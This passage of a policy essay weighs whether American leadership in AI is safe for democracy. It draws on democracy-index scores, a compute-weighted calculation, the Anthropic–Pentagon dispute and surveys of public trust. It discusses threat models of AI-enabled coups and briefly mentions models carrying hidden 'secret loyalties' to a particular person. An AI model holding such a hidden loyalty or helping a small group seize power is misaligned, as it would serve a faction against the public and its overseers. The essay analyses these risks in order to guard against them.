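2. The country that leads in AI is such a democracy.
3. It will remain one for as long as it holds the advantage.

Amodei had become more cautious by January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still supports arming democracies with AI, but "within limits". He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying potential abuser of AI and puts democracies that are competitive in AI next, ahead of AI companies and autocracies with large data centres. He adds that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, but doesn't name any.

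Amodei has a commercial interest in parts of this argument. Anthropic sells AI to the US government, and the chip export controls he supports hold back its Chinese competitors. His warnings about democratic governments are harder to explain this way, because they concern one of Anthropic's customers.

### The United States compared with China

The United States scored 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in 2025. Nord and colleagues place China among the lowest-scoring countries in the world, and its LDI has been about 0.04 in recent years. Even the lower end of the interval around the American score, 0.51, is more than ten times China's score. The United States would have to repeat its 2025 decline almost three times to reach China's level.

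In November 2026, American voters took both chambers of Congress from the president's party, and judges had spent much of the previous two years blocking his policies. In China, voters cannot remove the Communist Party and courts cannot overrule its leaders. If the only choice is between these two governments as they are now, the scores clearly favour the American one.

However, the gap was 0.71 in 2024 and 0.53 in 2025, so a quarter of it closed in one year. The LDI also describes how a government is restrained at home, which is of limited use to a foreigner who wonders how it will treat other countries. The United States captured Venezuela's president in a January 2026 raid that Congress had not approved. Venezuelans had no vote in the matter, and American courts offered them little protection.

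*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, makes this objection to Amodei. It argues that his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies is too simple at a time when the United States is using force against other countries. It recommends stronger international institutions instead, above all the United Nations.

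The objection is persuasive about American conduct abroad but less persuasive about the alternative. China and the United States can both veto UN Security Council decisions, so the UN could hardly restrain either country against its will. Aschenbrenner also doubts that a treaty would last, because a country that broke it and raced ahead might gain a permanent advantage. His argument assumes that other countries would notice too late, which depends on how well they could monitor one another's data centres.

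In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy whatever one thinks of the governments involved. He argues that the race is against America's security interests, mainly because nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. If he is right, the winner's democracy scores would matter very little.

### Democracy weighted by computing power

Nord and colleagues publish a world average LDI that weights each country by the size of its economy. This average peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36%, to about 0.38. They attribute the sharp drop in 2025 to the United States.

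The same method works for AI compute. Using Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere, the formula is:

Compute-weighted LDI = 0.72 × American LDI + 0.10 × Chinese LDI + 0.18 × average LDI elsewhere

The last figure is uncertain because the remaining compute is divided between democracies and autocracies such as the United Arab Emirates. The table therefore shows results with the rest of the world scored at 0.70, the same as Taiwan, and at 0.37, the ordinary world average. It uses a score of 0.04 for China, and any other value between 0 and 0.10 would change the results by less than 0.01.

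| American LDI | Rest of the world at 0.70 | Rest of the world at 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (as in 2015) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 (as in 2024) | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.57 (as in 2025) | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Every row uses the same compute shares, so the rows differ only because of the American score. The 2025 decline in that score lowers the result by 0.13 under either assumption. It lowers an unweighted average of 179 countries by only 0.001.

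If the American score had stayed at its 2024 level, about 18% of the world's AI compute would have had to move from the United States to China to lower the average by the same 0.13. American policy has concentrated on keeping chips out of China, but the decline of American institutions in 2025 lowered the average as much as a very large failure of that policy would have.

This is an illustration, not a measure of danger. Private companies own most of the American chips, and a government does not control every chip on its territory. The average also treats a loss of democracy in one country as equivalent to a transfer of power to another, which is debatable because a weakened American democracy can recover at the next election, while chips that have gone to China will not come back.

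### Whether a democracy would stay one while it leads

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government-led superintelligence project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He argues that only the government can provide the necessary security and chain of command, "regardless of the Administration". Trump's term runs until January 2029, so on this timetable the administration in office during the measured decline would also run the project.

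A lead of one to three years is long enough for a country's institutions to change considerably, as the American decline of 2025 shows. A country could therefore be a well-functioning democracy when it gains a decisive lead and become a much weaker one before its rivals catch up.

Another fall as steep looks unlikely, but that forecast depends on the opposition still being able to compete on roughly the same terms. A government with a decisive lead in AI might use it against domestic opponents as well as foreign rivals, and past elections provide no evidence about how that would end.

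The trend matters even though the United States still scores far higher than China. Current scores would be enough to decide which country to trust with a lead in AI if the lead lasted only a day. For a longer lead, it also matters how fast the restraints on a country's government can fail and whether the lead itself would speed up their failure.

### Which restraints matter for AI

A government could misuse AI to monitor its critics, decide whom to investigate or deport, spread propaganda, or direct weapons with few people involved. Different institutions could detect or stop these uses. The table shows what each institution could check, alongside the change raters recorded.

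| Institution | Recorded change | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | V-Dem's legislative constraints, 0.86 to 0.61 (2024 to 2025) | Funding for AI systems, rules on domestic use, secret programmes |
| Inspectors general and other watchdogs | V-Dem's executive oversight, 3.2 to 1.4 out of 4 (2023 to 2025) | How agencies use AI in practice, including on classified work |
| Civil service | The Century Foundation's score for freedom from partisan tests, full marks to zero (2024 to 2025) | Unlawful orders, which officials can refuse or report |
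| Press | V-Dem's freedom of expression, 0.94 to 0.73 (2023 to 2025) | Hidden uses that sources reveal to journalists |
| Courts | V-Dem's judicial constraints, 0.90 to 0.84 (2024 to 2025) | Illegal searches, unfair decisions about individuals, punishment of critics |

The courts held up best, but they depend on the other checks for information. A judge can rule only if somebody sues, and people have no reason to sue if they do not know that an AI system has analysed their messages. Usually an official has to notice the problem first and tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or a journalist. The recorded declines are largest in these early stages. A government could therefore obey every court order and still have much more freedom to misuse AI secretly than it had in 2023.

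Courts are also slow. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that elections, legal procedures and public deliberation can keep pace with decisions made at machine speed. A ruling that takes six months may be adequate for a tariff, but it would be much less use against an AI system that had already compiled a list of the government's opponents.

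Judicial independence offers little protection against a use of AI that no law forbids, even if a case reaches court quickly. Amodei gives the example of a government that records all conversations in public places, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. Sorting through so many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens.

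Congress is the most likely to recover, because from January 2027 its new Democratic majorities can investigate the government's use of AI. The watchdogs' independence will be harder to rebuild.

American states can also regulate AI, but the LDI does not score them as a separate check on the national government. The White House wants federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary money, and to limit funding if those rules would make the money less effective. The administration says it would respect "prudent" state laws and argues that burdensome rules waste federal money. Whatever its economic merits, the policy would give states a financial reason not to act as a check.

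### When a leader no longer needs people

The case for American leadership also depends on restraints that no index measures well. Aschenbrenner points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. He credits institutions and norms that have "withstood the test of hundreds of years" with preventing this, and one of his examples is that generals would refuse illegal orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that a small group could use AI to seize power. As they explain in the summary, even dictators now need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their decisions. If AI systems did this work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. The three researchers consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt such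 a coup, and include established democracies among the places where it could happen.

An AI system trained only to obey would not hold back or resign over an order, as some soldiers, police and prosecutors have. When President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Constitutional Court later cited this, along with resistance from citizens, as a reason the National Assembly was able to meet and vote against him. In the United States, prosecutors resigned in 2025 when superiors told them to bring cases they considered improper.

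Aschenbrenner recognises this danger in dictatorships, where he expects a robotic army and police force to be "perfectly obedient". The same obedience would help an elected president who wanted to stay in power, which weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that the old restraints would hold. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also presents a national project as part of the answer to Chinese competition, but it argues that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence and calls for new mechanisms to stop any one person or group from using it unchecked.

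In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson treats elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances as a separate threat from military coups. That threat is a form of executive aggrandizement, so the measured decline is directly relevant to it. The scores show that American institutions allowed a president to expand his power considerably in a single year while he still depended on human staff, though they cannot show that anyone intends to use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

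Defenders of American leadership in AI can reply that the same technology would be more dangerous under the Chinese government's control. China's leaders face no competitive elections, already run a high-tech surveillance state and have fewer legal obstacles to remove. An American president would still have to deal with scheduled elections, state governments, independent judges and several competing AI companies. Each of these could slow an abuse and leave more time to stop it, which matters if an abuse becomes harder to reverse as AI improves.

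This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it does not justify giving an American president unlimited use of AI. It also assumes that one country will gain a decisive lead. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence could defeat any opposition. A reader of the essay objects that dozens of serious competitors in rival countries make a single winner less likely. If the reader is right, keeping several developers independent may do more for democracy than ensuring that the most democratic country wins.

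### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Who should limit a government's use of AI became a practical question in 2026. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and worked with Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were already tense. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied this and emphasised how much he and the administration agreed on.

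In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for the mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to the military supply chain. Spill's *How to make sure AI doesn't spy on us* explains that the designation would have forced companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut business ties with Anthropic. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

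The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. It said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance, and that a company able to restrict a product in a crisis was a security risk. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI, since the government can legally buy detailed data about Americans in bulk. It also said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without people.

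Each side has a reasonable point about democracy. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a world in which companies decide what armies may do would not be democratic. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the head of a private company should not have sole command of superintelligence. But the government could have met this concern by choosing another supplier. A measure that threatens a company's other business can discourage other suppliers from refusing, much as Trump's orders against law firms could intimidate lawyers.

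The dispute also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said it had kept similar limits. When a government can replace a supplier within days, a company's rules protect the public only if its competitors adopt them or a law requires them.

A less prominent disagreement is about the answers AI models give. The White House wants the government to buy models only from developers that ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It presents this as a defence of free speech, and taxpayers have a fair interest in accurate tools. But the executive branch would judge what counts as bias, so developers that depend on government contracts would have a reason to avoid answers the president dislikes. V-Dem's experts already see more self-restraint in the American media.

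### Whom people trust

Public trust in the United States to regulate AI is low in much of the world. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports the median share of adults across 25 countries who trust each power to do so effectively.

| Power | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

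The United States leads China in trust by only ten points, a much smaller gap than in the democracy scores. Trust in the United States varies widely. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trust it, as do at least half in South Korea. People in most of the European countries surveyed broadly distrust it.

People trust their own governments more. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 55%, with the highest level in India and the lowest in Greece. India has by far the lowest LDI of the ten democracies compared earlier, so trust evidently does not follow V-Dem's scores. Indians may know their country better than foreign readers of an index do, or they may just like their government.

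Party and ideology explain some of the differences in trust. In the United States, 44% of adults trust their country to regulate AI and 47% do not. Trust is 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 36% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trust the United States on AI, compared with 15% of people on the left. These answers seem to reflect people's opinions of the government in power at least as much as their judgement of courts and legislatures.

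The survey measured trust to regulate AI, which is different from trust to hold a decisive advantage in it. The European Union may have come first partly because people associate it with rules for technology. Few Europeans who trust it to regulate chatbots were considering whether they would also trust it with an army of autonomous drones.

American opinion also differs from American policy. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that, in all 50 states, more people fear AI regulation will be too weak than fear it will go too far. The White House's plan begins by promising to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". A democratic government can reasonably depart from public opinion on a technical subject, but the claim that a democracy will use AI as its citizens want has weak support here.

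### What the indices leave out

The indices score governments, but companies build and run most frontier AI. None of the indices covers who can dismiss the head of an AI company, whether its staff can report abuses safely, or who decides what a model will refuse to do. Amodei ranks AI companies among the potential abusers of AI because they control large data centres and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

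Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about the companies' own safeguards. Amodei points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry needs to go further. Aschenbrenner says such arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. A high LDI would not settle this disagreement, since a company in a healthy democracy can still be badly governed.

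No one built these indices to predict how a country would behave with a decisive technological lead, and V-Dem's historical data contain almost no comparable cases. The nearest is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Southern states were still preventing most of their Black citizens from voting, but the United States did not use the monopoly to conquer its rivals, which shows that a flawed democracy can act with restraint abroad.

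The nuclear precedent is a poor guide to AI because nuclear weapons are almost useless for controlling a country's own population. A president could use AI to read citizens' messages and replace uncooperative officials, so the quality of domestic restraints on presidential power matters more than it did in 1945.

Even an accurate score could give false reassurance. Experts rate whether courts and legislatures restrain the government while it still needs large numbers of people to carry out its decisions. If AI removed that need, a country could keep a good score until its leader first tried to exploit the change, and the score would then fall too late to serve as a warning.

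### Sharing leadership among democracies

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) develops Amodei's earlier proposal for a coalition. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and deny key supplies to adversaries. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Amodei hopes the benefits of membership would persuade less democratic countries to accept the same conditions.

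A coalition would reduce the risk of depending on one country's institutions. Most potential members score higher than the United States and have not shared its recent decline. But the partnership would be unequal, because one member has 72% of the world's AI compute. Amodei wants each country to keep full authority over its own affairs, and he does not explain who would act if the United States broke the rules.

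The other members would have some influence, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could together slow American AI development considerably by withholding chips, memory and chipmaking machines. They would hesitate, though, because Taiwan and South Korea in particular rely on American military protection. The conditions of membership would therefore restrain smaller countries much more reliably than the United States, unless the other members also had some of the most capable models and enough compute to run them.

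### Legal limits on government use

Amodei would ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He supports using it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) considers such remedies more valuable than the warnings in Amodei's essay.

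His later, more specific proposals would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, and stop the government from buying bulk data about Americans for surveillance. They would also give people facing legal or regulatory action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. That right would help a defendant in a tax case, but not people who don't know the government is watching them.

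Such laws would still need enforcement, and most of the legal experts in Bright Line Watch's survey say federal officials are already disobeying court orders. Amodei proposes building part of the enforcement into the technology. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and a court or legal review panel might hold an off switch. Enforcement would then depend less on officials' goodwill, provided that they could not replace or retrain the system.

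A new regulator would face a related problem. Amodei wants mandatory tests for the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the firing of Rebecca Slaughter, Congress can no longer count on making such an agency independent of the president. A president could threaten to block the models of a company that had refused him something else. Amodei would limit the power to four kinds of risk, add protections against political favouritism, and let approved private organisations do the testing. These protections would depend heavily on the courts, the restraint that has weakened least.

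### Conditions on access

Davidson and colleagues want to prevent a few officials or executives from having exclusive use of the most capable AI systems. Under their proposals, AI developers would share access with several independent groups, set rules against misuse and check their models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or official could control all of them.

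Giving Congress, the courts and inspectors general their own access to capable AI systems would address the weakness in oversight most directly. An inspector general could use one to examine millions of records of how an agency had used its models, too many for human staff to read. But each additional user makes theft or leaks more likely, and *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that oversight must not make the United States too slow to compete with China. Having cleared investigators work inside secure government facilities would create less risk of theft or leaks than sending copies of a model to outside organisations.

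The timing of these measures matters as much as their content, because a president is unlikely to accept new limits after AI has made him less dependent on Congress. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* recommends assuming that Americans will one day elect a would-be tyrant and designing safeguards that would survive it. The new Congress could not easily override a presidential veto, so its best opportunity is probably the annual defence bill, where it could attach a ban on autonomous weapons in domestic policing and a requirement that inspectors general have access to the military's AI systems. The president could still veto the bill, but he would also be rejecting the military programmes in it.
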